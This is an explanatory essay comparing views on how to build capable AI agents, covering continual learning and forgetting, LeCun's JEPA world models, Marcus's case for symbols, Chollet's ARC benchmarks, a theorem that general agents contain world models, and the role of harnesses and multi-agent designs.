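Suppose the agent estimates its chance of success at 0.3 on the practice's home page and at 0.6 after opening a calendar with a free Tuesday morning. The click that opened the calendar scores +0.3. If the agent then presses "Back" and loses the form, the estimate might drop to 0.2, and that click scores −0.4. Training can use δ in place of the single score R − b, so the agent can learn which click was the mistake without waiting for the end of the task. The estimates must also be learned, and bad ones would lead training to reward the wrong clicks.

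Patel worried that a reward carries too little information to teach an agent a whole job. Sutton answered that the agent also learns from everything else it observes, by building a world model, an internal representation that predicts the results of an action. The agent can check each prediction against what happens next, whether or not it receives a reward.

### Two students, and a change of mind

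Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel's interview from November 2025, he described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduced a second bug and, when told about it, brought back the first. He found this hard to reconcile with the same models' excellent test scores.

In his explanation, Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, but more extreme. Developers choose which tasks to use for reinforcement learning, and he suspects that they take inspiration from the tests they want their models to do well on. A model that generalises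 poorly will then score well on those tests but perform disappointingly on other tasks.

Sutskever accepts that evolution could give people a head start over models in vision and movement. But he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than models need. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. He said he has ideas about what it is, but wouldn't discuss them.

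He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference without transforming everything, and said that the field was returning to an "age of research". A year later, that forecast is hard to judge because developers have changed their methods as well as their scale. The analogy of the students now looks weaker in mathematics, because AI solved open problems in 2026 and no model could have been drilled on answers that did not yet exist. The analogy still fits the complaint about ordinary work, where the difficulty is often that each workplace is different.

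Sutskever imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would then be part of the training.

Karpathy has changed his mind the most, at least about how useful agents are. In October 2025, he told Patel that it would take about a decade to make agents work like an employee or intern, partly because "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it". Within months, he was handing most of his programming to them. The Decoder reports that he thinks agents crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that he called that month a tipping point in a March 2026 interview. When an agent fails now, he often blames the person using it. In a transcript published by Versolexis, he gives the examples of poor instructions in a file the agent reads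 and an inadequate memory tool.

These agents lacked the continual learning that he had listed as missing. So either it mattered less for programming than he had thought, or instruction files and memory tools partly substituted for it.

### Context, notes and weights

A deployed agent can keep what it learns in three places: its context window, notes that it searches later, and the model's weights (its parameters). For example, it might learn from a user's correction that the dentist's website logs people out after ten minutes and that the user prefers the last appointment of the day there.

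Models make very good use of what is in the context window. Karpathy compares the window to working memory, and knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Patel has quantified the difference for Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024. It has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have room for about 0.075 bits per token of training text. The model stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context window, roughly 35 million times as much.

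This makes the context window excellent for remembering details, but extending it takes a lot of memory. In his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers fitting an employee's first six months into it. At Llama's rate, 500,000 tokens of text would need about 160 gigabytes. Patel puts an hour of video at around a million tokens, or 320 gigabytes, so a thousand working hours of watching a screen would need about 320 terabytes. Newer designs need much less memory, and an agent can take occasional screenshots instead of watching video. Even so, a job that consists mainly of documents looks much easier to fit than one spent using software all day.

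Keeping notes, as Codex does, takes less compute than updating a model's weights. The harness saves a line such as "dentist: last slot, logs out after ten minutes", and the model reads it before the next booking. Users can also inspect and correct notes, which they can't do with weights.

Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another beginner, who does the same. However good the notes become, no student ever gets to practise. The comparison seems right for skills that depend on speed or touch, but too pessimistic for a preference about dentists, which fits in one line, or for procedures that a competent reader can follow. Most errands probably depend more on information that can be written down than on practised skill, but some don't. For example, an assistant who has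 worked for someone for years knows which meetings that person would rather miss, but may not be able to explain in writing how to tell.

### Why changing the weights is hard

Training a neural network on something new tends to make it worse at what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and an example with two weights is enough to show how it happens.

Let a tiny network give each appointment a score of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where 1 means "take the first free slot" and 0 means "take the last". The input x₁ is 1 for every appointment, and x₂ is 1 only for the dentist. At the start, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the network takes the first slot everywhere. Now the user asks for the last slot at the dentist. The score should have been 0 and was 1, an error of 1. Ordinary training changes each weight by

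−(step size) × (error) × (input)

With a step size of 0.5, both weights fall by 0.5. The dentist's score is now 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as the user wanted. But the score for a haircut has also dropped, from 1 to 0.5, although the correction wasn't about haircuts. Changing only w₂, to −1, would have made both answers right. A single correction doesn't indicate which weight to change, and a large model has billions of weights, many of which serve several skills.

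Developers can reduce the problem by averaging over many people. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, and it regularly updates Tab using data on which suggestions people accept. Patel says Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. With so many examples in each update, one odd case is unlikely to wreck the model, but for the same reason no single user can teach it anything. Javed wants to teach his own copy something specific, without competing with 100,000 other people over what the shared model should learn.

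Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size, which the network would also learn. In the example, w₁ would have a step size near 0 and w₂ a step size near 1, so the correction would not affect haircuts. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network that trains for a long time loses its initial variety and becomes worse at learning anything new. This second method, continual backprop, was published in *Nature*. Javed says, however, that developers can't just switch an existing model to these algorithms, because it would have to learn the step sizes from the start of training. At the scale of today's models, Sutton's solution is still a research plan and would be expensive to test.

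Another approach keeps the existing model and tries to copy lessons from its context window into its weights. Patel describes a technique called on-policy self-distillation, which uses two versions of the same model. The "teacher" has the whole record c of a long session in its context window, and the "student" doesn't. The student attempts a task, and training reduces

Σ D( p_student(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), p_teacher(· | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

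where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are for the next token, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the student's attempt. Suppose that, at the dentist's calendar, the teacher gives the last slot a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1. Training moves the student towards 0.9, and later it picks the last slot without having the record in view.

This method doesn't need an automatic check of whether the task succeeded, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. But it assumes that the teacher drew the right lesson from the session. If the teacher mistook a one-off request for a lasting preference, the student would learn the mistake. Patel also notes that after the student makes an error, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken, which makes the comparison less useful. Changing the weights for one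 user could still disturb other skills, although Patel expects smaller, more targeted changes than training on the transcript itself would produce.

### Practising before the work starts

An agent could also explore unfamiliar software before anyone gives it a job. In *OSExpert*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 113 tasks in six programs, including the image editor GIMP, the data-analysis tool Tableau and a word processor that the team had built with a deliberately unusual layout.

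The agent begins by listing the buttons and menus on the opening screen. It tries one, looks at the result and decides whether to go further, stop or retry. When it learns how to do something, it saves the steps as a skill, with a short description of when to use them. It then restarts the program, repeats the steps that lead to the next unexplored branch and carries on from there. Afterwards it combines simple skills into longer ones. It also records what it repeatedly failed to do, so it can give up early on a hopeless request.

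On long tasks, the best existing agents succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the agent that had explored. Existing agents took between 5 and 50 times as long as human experts, and exploration closed about 80% of that gap. The agent explored each program only once, and nobody edited its skills. But Liu and colleagues supplied a library of techniques for delicate actions, such as calling a separate tool to trace the outline of an object, so exploration may not explain all of the improvement.

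OSExpert relies mostly on notes, which it saves as skills, but it also trains some weights. The researchers trained a small language model to turn a skill's description into a complete plan. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they stored a separate set for each program. This avoids much of the forgetting problem, because training on GIMP can't overwrite what the agent learned about Tableau. A separate set for each user might also work.

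The method also depends on being able to restart the program at any time, which is impossible with a clinic. Patel makes this point about training in general. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task on identical copies of the code, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. He used this to explain why agents had been slow to improve at operating computers, but newer models do well on OSWorld, and developers can build replicas of common websites for agents to practise on. The argument still seems right for winning a court case or running a business, where each attempt takes months and changes the conditions for the next.

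Patel suggests, more speculatively, that an agent could "dream" by building its own simulation of what it has seen and practising there. He cites EfficientZero, a program that came a couple of years after AlphaZero and would probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. It played dozens of imagined steps for every real one. EfficientZero also seems to contradict Sutton's 2026 claim that nobody in the field had shown a system that learns a world model and then plans with it, though Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. An Atari game is far easier to simulate than a user's working life, and Sutton and Javed expect any simulation to leave out most of what matters.

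### Will long context and notes do?

Believers in scale can accept much of this and still say that the weights don't need to change. The 2025 Interconnects post argues that continual learning is a problem of building systems around the model. Few people have given a model all the relevant records of their job. The writer's complete newsletter archive was an estimated 500,000 tokens, which would already have fitted into some models' context windows. The writer expects better memory features and retrieval to produce something that looks the same as continual learning, even if it works quite differently from how a person learns.

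Patel disagrees with the economic side of the case but sets it out fairly. The argument is that models need enormous amounts of training data, but developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Users notice how fast the model learns within a session, and that keeps improving.

He replies that an agent that learns only within a session wastes most of its experience. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing goes to serving users, and says this computing does almost nothing to improve the model. He also cites Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. He asks why practice on short tasks would carry over to running a business if it doesn't carry over to long tasks.

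Patel asked Amodei why companies still pay to teach models particular programs, a question that goes back to an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. This spending is weaker evidence than it seems that humanlike learners are far off, because a company that expected one in two years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel today.

Anthropic's staff were more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports Amodei's view that continual learning may turn out easier than it seems, and a prediction by his colleague Sholto Douglas that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Whether Douglas's prediction came true depends on what counts as learning. If keeping notes counts, agents have made real progress. But when Patel wrote his 2026 essay, he knew of no deployed model whose weights learned different things for different users. A footnote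 in Silver and Sutton's essay allows an agent to adapt "by any means", including through its context, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's later complaint that the weights never change.

### A trial with one user's errands

Following people's recurring errands for a couple of months could settle much of this dispute. One group of users would get an agent that keeps nothing between sessions. A second group would get the same model with a long context window and searchable notes, and a third would get all of that plus regular weight updates from the user's sessions. The study would have to assign users at random, since two agents can't both book the same appointment. The main measures would be the share of errands in which the agent met every requirement and how often a user had to repeat a correction.

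Telling an 80% success rate from a 70% one takes about 290 errands in each group, by the usual statistical standards. A single user with five errands a day would need eight weeks to reach that number, and because one person's errands resemble each other, each group would need many users. The researchers should also retest skills the users never asked for, to catch forgetting, and change something halfway through, such as the layout of the dentist's website. An agent that has absorbed the old layout into its weights would have to unlearn it, while one that keeps notes may only need to replace a line. Javed's example of adapting to change is people who lose their internal sense of where their limbs are and relearn to walk, over two or three years, by watching their feet.

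If the second group's agents performed as well as the third's throughout, long context and notes would be enough for this kind of work, even if they fall short for scientific discovery. If they levelled off after two weeks while the third group's kept improving, Sutton and Patel would have the evidence their side has so far lacked. A small lead might not justify training and storing extra weights for every user.

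## The view that the network needs a different design

Every agent in that trial would run on the same kind of network, a transformer that learned to predict tokens. Some critics think this design is the problem, though they disagree about what to change. Yann LeCun wants networks that predict something more abstract than words or pixels and plan with those predictions. Gary Marcus wants explicit symbols and rules. François Chollet, who created a well-known set of puzzles for testing AI, argues that current models need far too much preparation for each skill they show.

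### Predicting without the pixels

LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. His new company, AMI, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July LeCun still considered language models useful but didn't expect them to lead to real intelligence. He thinks a child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks he estimated that a child's optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. Over the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake, that comes to about 115 terabytes, roughly as much data as the text behind a large language model. The comparison is loose because most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before.

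Predicting video is harder than predicting text in one respect. A language model can give every token in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. Even a small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains nearly 200,000 numbers. A network that predicts all of them has to work on details that are impossible to get right, such as the position of each blade of grass in a field. On a clinic's website the equivalent might be a rotating advertisement, when the agent only needs to know whether Tuesday at 9:40 is still free. (LeCun also argues that errors multiply when a model generates one token after another, which is a separate question.)

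In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It relies on encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers called a representation. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a large version at Meta, with LeCun as a co-author. One training step goes as follows:

1. The training program takes a short video clip y and makes a copy x with some patches missing.
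2. An encoder E turns the damaged copy into a representation.
3. A second encoder Ē turns the complete clip into a representation.
4. A predictor P receives E(x) and the positions of the missing patches, and guesses what Ē produced for them.
5. The loss is the distance between the guess and the target, |P(E(x), positions) − Ē(y)|, and training adjusts E and P to reduce it.

Because this loss doesn't require reconstructing the pixels, the encoders can leave out the grass, but they could also leave out everything else. If both encoders gave the same numbers for every clip, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, a failure called collapse. To prevent it, V-JEPA 2 doesn't train the second encoder directly, but sets its weights to a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights.

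V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, and it too benefited from scale. The team increased the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos and the model from 300 million to a billion parameters, trained for longer, and used longer, higher-resolution clips. Together these changes raised average accuracy on six recognition tests from 84.2% to 88.2%. LeCun's case for a new design is therefore compatible with scaling, as long as developers scale the right design.

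### Planning with a robot arm

At this point the model could fill gaps in a video, but it had not learned the effects of its own actions. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, with records of the gripper's movements. This predictor estimates the representation of the next frame from a movement and the representation of the current frame.

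To give the robot a job, a person supplies a picture of the finished result. The program encodes that picture and searches for actions with a low cost, where

cost(actions) = |P(current representation, actions) − E(goal picture)|

Suppose a representation were two numbers, the gripper's position from left to right and its height. The gripper is at (2, 5) and the goal is (4, 5). Moving right by 1 should lead to (3, 5), which is 1 away from the goal, while moving up by 1 should lead to (2, 6), which is 3 away, so the search selects the move to the right. In the real system, each round of the search tries 800 random movements, keeps the best and samples new ones around them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture and the planning starts again.

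Assran and colleagues compared this with Octo, an earlier model they had trained further to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure is an average over ten trials in each of two labs, and the robot training data included nothing from either lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
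| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The arm did better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, even though grasping should be easier. Some of the gap may be luck, because there were so few trials. The arm also had more help with the pick-and-place task, from pictures of two intermediate stages and a fixed schedule for switching from one to the next.

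A comparison with Cosmos, a model that generates video, bears more directly on LeCun's argument. The team adapted Cosmos to plan the way V-JEPA 2 does and ran it in one of the labs. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and failed all 20 attempts to pick up and place an object. This supports planning over representations, but the comparison was uneven. Assran and colleagues did the adaptation themselves, in what they believed was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and they tried only 80 movements per round with it, compared with 800 for V-JEPA 2.

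This system lacks several things a personal agent would need. Users state their wishes in words, and few could supply a picture of a correctly booked appointment. V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about videos only after the team connected it to a language model. The team also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked, and they acknowledge that the model's predictions get worse the further ahead it predicts.

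### LeCun's results in 2026

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, simplified the design, again with LeCun as a co-author. Their model uses one encoder for both the present and the next frame, and its loss has only two parts:

loss = (prediction error)² + 0.1 × (penalty for a badly spread set of representations)

The penalty grows as the representations depart from a Gaussian distribution, a cloud spread evenly in every direction. To measure this, the program projects the representations onto 1,024 random lines and tests the spread along each. A collapsed encoder puts every point in the same place and gets a heavy penalty, so the design no longer needs a second encoder to prevent collapse.

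The whole model has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a comparable model that uses a large pre-trained encoder. It beat that model at pushing a block into position, but did slightly worse at moving a cube in 3D and even worse at the simplest task, walking between two rooms. Maes and colleagues also tested whether it had learned some physics. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object teleported, but not reliably when an object changed colour.

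All of these tasks took place in simple simulations. When Maes and colleagues turned the model's predictions back into pictures, the general scene was right but details such as the angle of the robot's gripper were partly missing. Missing details would be a serious problem for an agent reading a calendar, where 9:20 and 9:40 differ by a few pixels. The model can also plan only over short horizons. Maes and colleagues hope to fix this with a hierarchy of models that plan at different levels of detail. *H-JEPA* (October 2026) pursues that idea for planning from images.

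Some of LeCun's predictions have failed. In a January 2022 podcast, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a hypothetical "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn this. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. His claim that planning over representations takes less compute has held up better. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites the 16-second result and reports that predicting representations, given the action, is key to planning with a JEPA.

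No one has yet tested whether his design can produce a general-purpose agent. In September 2026, an AMI vice-president said the company was in a "research and building phase" and gave no product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Models that generate pixels have kept improving. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that produces up to a minute of sharp video and gets better with more training compute. This progress weakens the claim that predicting pixels is a dead end, although a convincing video isn't evidence that a model can plan.

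### Marcus's case for symbols

Marcus's objection is older than the transformer. In the 1990s he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. Copying is one of the simplest rules, but the networks got odd numbers wrong.

A four-digit version shows why. Even binary numbers always end in 0, so the last input is 0 in every training example. Training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on the connection from the last input never changes. The network does learn that the last output should be 0, so it answers 1110 when given 1111.

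A programmer would write the identity rule as f(x) = x, where x is a symbol that can stand for any number, including numbers nobody has tried. Marcus thinks that reliable reasoning needs operations of this kind, and that a network trained on examples only approximates them near the examples it has seen. For a booking agent, "reject any slot on a Wednesday" is such a rule. Two lines of ordinary code will apply it on every website. A language model will probably apply it too, but could fail on some sites.

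Gary Marcus replied to Gato in May 2022 with *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, in which he accused the field of substituting huge amounts of data for intelligence. He pointed out that some of the captions in Gato's paper misdescribed the pictures, and argued that making the network bigger wouldn't give it the understanding it lacked. In a July 2025 essay, he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had "accidentally vindicated" his position, because they do better when they can write and run code. He also counts systems like AlphaProof as examples of the design he wanted, because a neural network proposes steps and a program with strict logical rules checks them.

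This is a fair point about what works, but it's a weaker case for redesigning the network, because in both examples the symbols are in a separate program and the neural network can remain a transformer that predicts tokens. Someone who believes in scale could say that the model learned to use a calculator, though Marcus could reply that it needed one.

His record is mixed. His March 2022 article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, was wrong as a forecast of stalled progress. Later that year he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet against human-level AI by 2029 and proposed five tests. One was to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check, which now looks like a poor choice because AI has advanced so fast in mathematics. Another, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, still looks demanding. He was right that enlarging Gato's recipe wouldn't be enough, at least in the sense that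 developers took a different route to the agents of 2026. Nobody has trained a network with symbols inside it at a comparable scale, so it is still unknown whether they would make agents more reliable.

### Chollet's two booking agents

Imagine two agents that each book appointments correctly nine times in ten. One practised on 100,000 booking websites and the other on ten. Their skill is equal, but Chollet would call the second far more intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A stripped-down version of his formula is

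intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

where the average covers tasks that the system has learned to a given standard. Extra training data can raise a system's skill as far as anyone likes, but it also raises the bottom of the fraction. Chollet therefore thinks a high score tells us little until we know what preparation went into it. A believer in scale might answer that users don't care. The agent with 100,000 practice sites is just as useful, until it meets a website unlike any of them.

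To measure this efficiency, Chollet built ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule and needs only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that two people solved 97% and 98% of the private puzzles in the original set. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training.

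Chollet has also had to revise his views. When he and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in June 2024, they said progress towards AGI had stalled. Pre-training alone had raised scores on the original puzzles only from 0% with GPT-3 to about 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, however, OpenAI's o3 reached about 76% by reasoning at length before it answered. Chollet and colleagues now accept that reasoning models have some "fluid intelligence", the ability to handle new problems. They think the remaining gap in accuracy on both puzzle sets is mainly an engineering problem.

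Chollet and colleagues still see a gap in efficiency. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. They also suspect that models have learned from material about the test. In one run, Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colours, green for 3 and magenta for 6, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model had learned from ARC data, but they can't tell how much this raised its score.

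Two much smaller systems are the best evidence that design matters for efficiency. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, revises a draft answer up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, with only 76,000 parameters, trains from scratch on each puzzle, using only that puzzle's data, and searches for the shortest description that accounts for the examples. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. Neither system can do a personal agent's work, such as reading email, so they show only that a specialized design can learn one kind of task efficiently.

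Chollet and his colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI could reliably automate any task for which a model has enough background knowledge and a way to check its answers. That claim has held up very well. Mathematics and programming both meet these conditions. They also wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough for "paradigm-shifting innovation" belonged to science fiction. That looks less certain after a year in which AI solved famous open problems, though solving a problem doesn't require learning efficiently. Their proposal that a general agent needs to separate knowledge from reasoning is untested. They are trying to measure efficiency directly with ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the earlier static puzzles with unfamiliar interactive games.

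### A theorem about world models

LeCun's argument assumes that a capable agent needs a world model. The world is hard to model, so many researchers once hoped to build agents without one. Gato, for its part, never had to predict what its actions would do. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under certain conditions, a capable agent must have a world model.

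The theorem concerns an agent in a world with a finite number of states. The agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities of moving between states never change, and there are at least two possible actions. The agent sees everything and always acts the same way given the same circumstances and goal. Goals can have several stages, such as "reach the calendar, then a free slot, then the confirmation page". The agent must be competent at goals with up to n stages, meaning that its chance of success on each one is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

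Let p be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can watch which actions the agent picks for different goals can calculate an estimate of p whose error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If pressing "Confirm" on a booking site works 80% of the time, and the agent handles goals of 101 stages with δ = 0.1, the estimate of that 80% is within about 6 percentage points. With δ = 0.5, meaning the agent may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is still within 8 points. An agent that handles such long goals must therefore have quite a precise model of its world, even if it often fails.

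The proof works by offering the agent a choice of bets. For example, an agent might have to press "Confirm" ten times, returning to the same page after each attempt. It can aim for at most r successes or for more than r, and its first action shows which it has chosen. When r is 7, the chance of more than seven successes is 68%, so a good agent aims for more than seven. When r is 8, the chance of more than eight is only 38%, so it aims for at most eight. The switch at 8 out of 10 shows that the button works about 80% of the time. Repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers a complete model of the world without looking inside the network.

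Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need such a model. They construct an agent that always makes the best immediate choice but whose behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. They then tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model was still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

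A real booking website doesn't fit the assumptions well, because other patients take slots, the design changes and the agent sees only its own screen. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the conditions, so that the result also covers agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. The extended result applies only if the agent does more than half as well as the best possible one. Cifuentes also points out that the goals in this result refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can reach one without being able to tell that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may not need to know the underlying world at all. The proof also doesn't take into account how long the agent takes, so an agent that wanders at random until it reaches the right state can count as optimal,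 even though the delay would matter to a user waiting for an appointment.

### What it costs to learn the model

The theorem supports LeCun's claim that general agents need world models, but it doesn't favour his architecture. It applies to any sufficiently competent network, including a transformer trained only to predict tokens. If a much larger Gato could reach varied, multi-step goals, it would have to contain a world model, even if nobody had designed one into it.

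Defenders of a new design can answer that the theorem describes what a finished agent must contain, but not how much data and computing it takes to train one. Richens and colleagues note that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and possibly much harder. They think this favours designs that learn the model explicitly. That seems a reasonable guess, but they don't compare the data and computing needed to learn a model explicitly with what is needed for one to emerge from other training.

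Chollet's complaint about efficiency therefore still stands, because an agent could satisfy the theorem after practising on ten websites or ten million. Marcus's complaint also stands, because in a finite world a large enough table of probabilities counts as a world model, even though it has no entry for a situation that nobody has recorded. The network that copies even numbers could have a perfect model of a world without odd numbers.

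LeCun's design is also only one of several ways to build an explicit world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models of how an environment changes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to build a world model out of a language model. It trains the model to predict how the environment will respond to an agent's action, then either uses the model as a separate simulator or combines it with the agent. For errands done in software, this may be easier than learning a world model from video, because much of what the agent needs to predict is text.

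## The view that the software around the model matters as much

Developers who build an agent around a simulator such as *Qwen-AgentWorld* have to decide when to call it, what information to give it and whether to trust its output. Some researchers think these decisions matter about as much as the model itself. In their view, a useful agent combines a model, a memory, tools and checks, so neither scale nor network design is enough to produce one alone.

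Besides saving notes, a booking agent's harness can look up the user's calendar, reject unsuitable slots in ordinary code, and report success only after the page shows a reference number. Any of these could turn a failed booking into a successful one without changing the model's weights.

*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) calls work on these parts "system scaling", as opposed to improving the model through size, data or training. The paper accepts that better models still matter, but argues that once a model is capable enough, many further gains on long tasks depend on the design of the system around it. If that is right, the scores people report for a model measure the model and its harness together.

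### Many specialists or one learner

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, try to prove that a team of specialised agents will beat one big learner. They quote the Gato paper as an example of the view they oppose.

They call their first argument the Average Trap. A single model has to use one set of parameters for every task, and the best parameters for one task are rarely the best for another. For a model with one parameter, the extra error from sharing it is roughly

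Σ (share of task k) × ½ × (curvature of task k) × (shared value − best value for task k)²

where the curvature measures how quickly errors grow as the parameter moves away from its best value. Suppose the parameter sets how many times an agent checks with its user before acting. Grocery orders go best at 1 and visa applications at 3, and the loss on each is the squared distance from its best value. If the two jobs are equally common, the best shared value is 2, with a loss of 1 on each job. Two separate agents would have no loss at all. If errors on visa forms cost three times as much, the shared value moves to 2.5 and the loss on groceries rises to 2.25.

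Adding one more parameter removes the problem. If the number of checks is 1 + 2x, where x is 1 for visa applications and 0 for groceries, a single model can give both jobs their best value. A large network has billions of parameters and can adjust its behavior to the job, so it may not need to compromise much. Liao and colleagues reply that the penalty is mild for related tasks and grows as the range of tasks broadens. Gato is some evidence for this, since it did worse at Atari than a network of the same size trained only on Atari. But Gato was small, and sharing a network among tasks should hurt performance less as models grow.

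The second argument is that several specialists need less data than a single learner. If a task depends on D independent features, a learner that assumes nothing about the task needs about (1/ε)^D examples to reduce its error to ε. K specialists that each handle only d features need about (K/ε)^d examples in total. For ten features overall, five specialists with three features each and a target error of 0.1, the single learner needs 10 billion examples and the specialists need 125,000.

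The comparison is unfair to the single learner because it assumes the learner never discovers that a grocery order depends on only three of the ten features, which is the kind of pattern neural networks are meant to find. The calculation also assumes a network large enough to fit all its training examples, and such a network has little need for the compromises of the Average Trap. Specialists may also miss what they could have learned about one task from another.

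A team also needs a router to assign each job to a specialist, and the router will sometimes choose the wrong one. Liao and colleagues argue that routing errors increase with the number of specialists, so an intermediate number is best. Their formula doesn't quite show this, because the specialists' own error also contains a factor of K. Adding agents therefore increases both error terms unless each new split makes the individual jobs simpler. That is plausible, but the formula treats the difficulty of the jobs as fixed.

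For chains of agents, they recommend checks that filter out errors after a long series of steps and just before a critical decision, such as pressing "Confirm". One such check is a second model that criticises the first one's work.

Liao and colleagues also discuss mixture-of-experts networks, in which a learned gate sends each input to a few of many sub-networks. They count the success of these networks as support for routing, but it also shows that one network can learn to route internally. Another objection is that teams of agents often fail in practice. Liao and colleagues attribute these failures to poor design, but their theorem covers only well-designed systems, so it is hard to see which failure would count against it.

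Researchers can measure the software's contribution more directly by keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness. ARC-AGI-3 provides the cleanest such comparison so far.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, starting with one easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

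The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a fairly typical successful human took, which fits Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that completes three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. One that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as a human scores only 25%.

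Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning, searching through notes or running code. A harness that lets the model try out moves in a simulator can therefore raise the score a lot.

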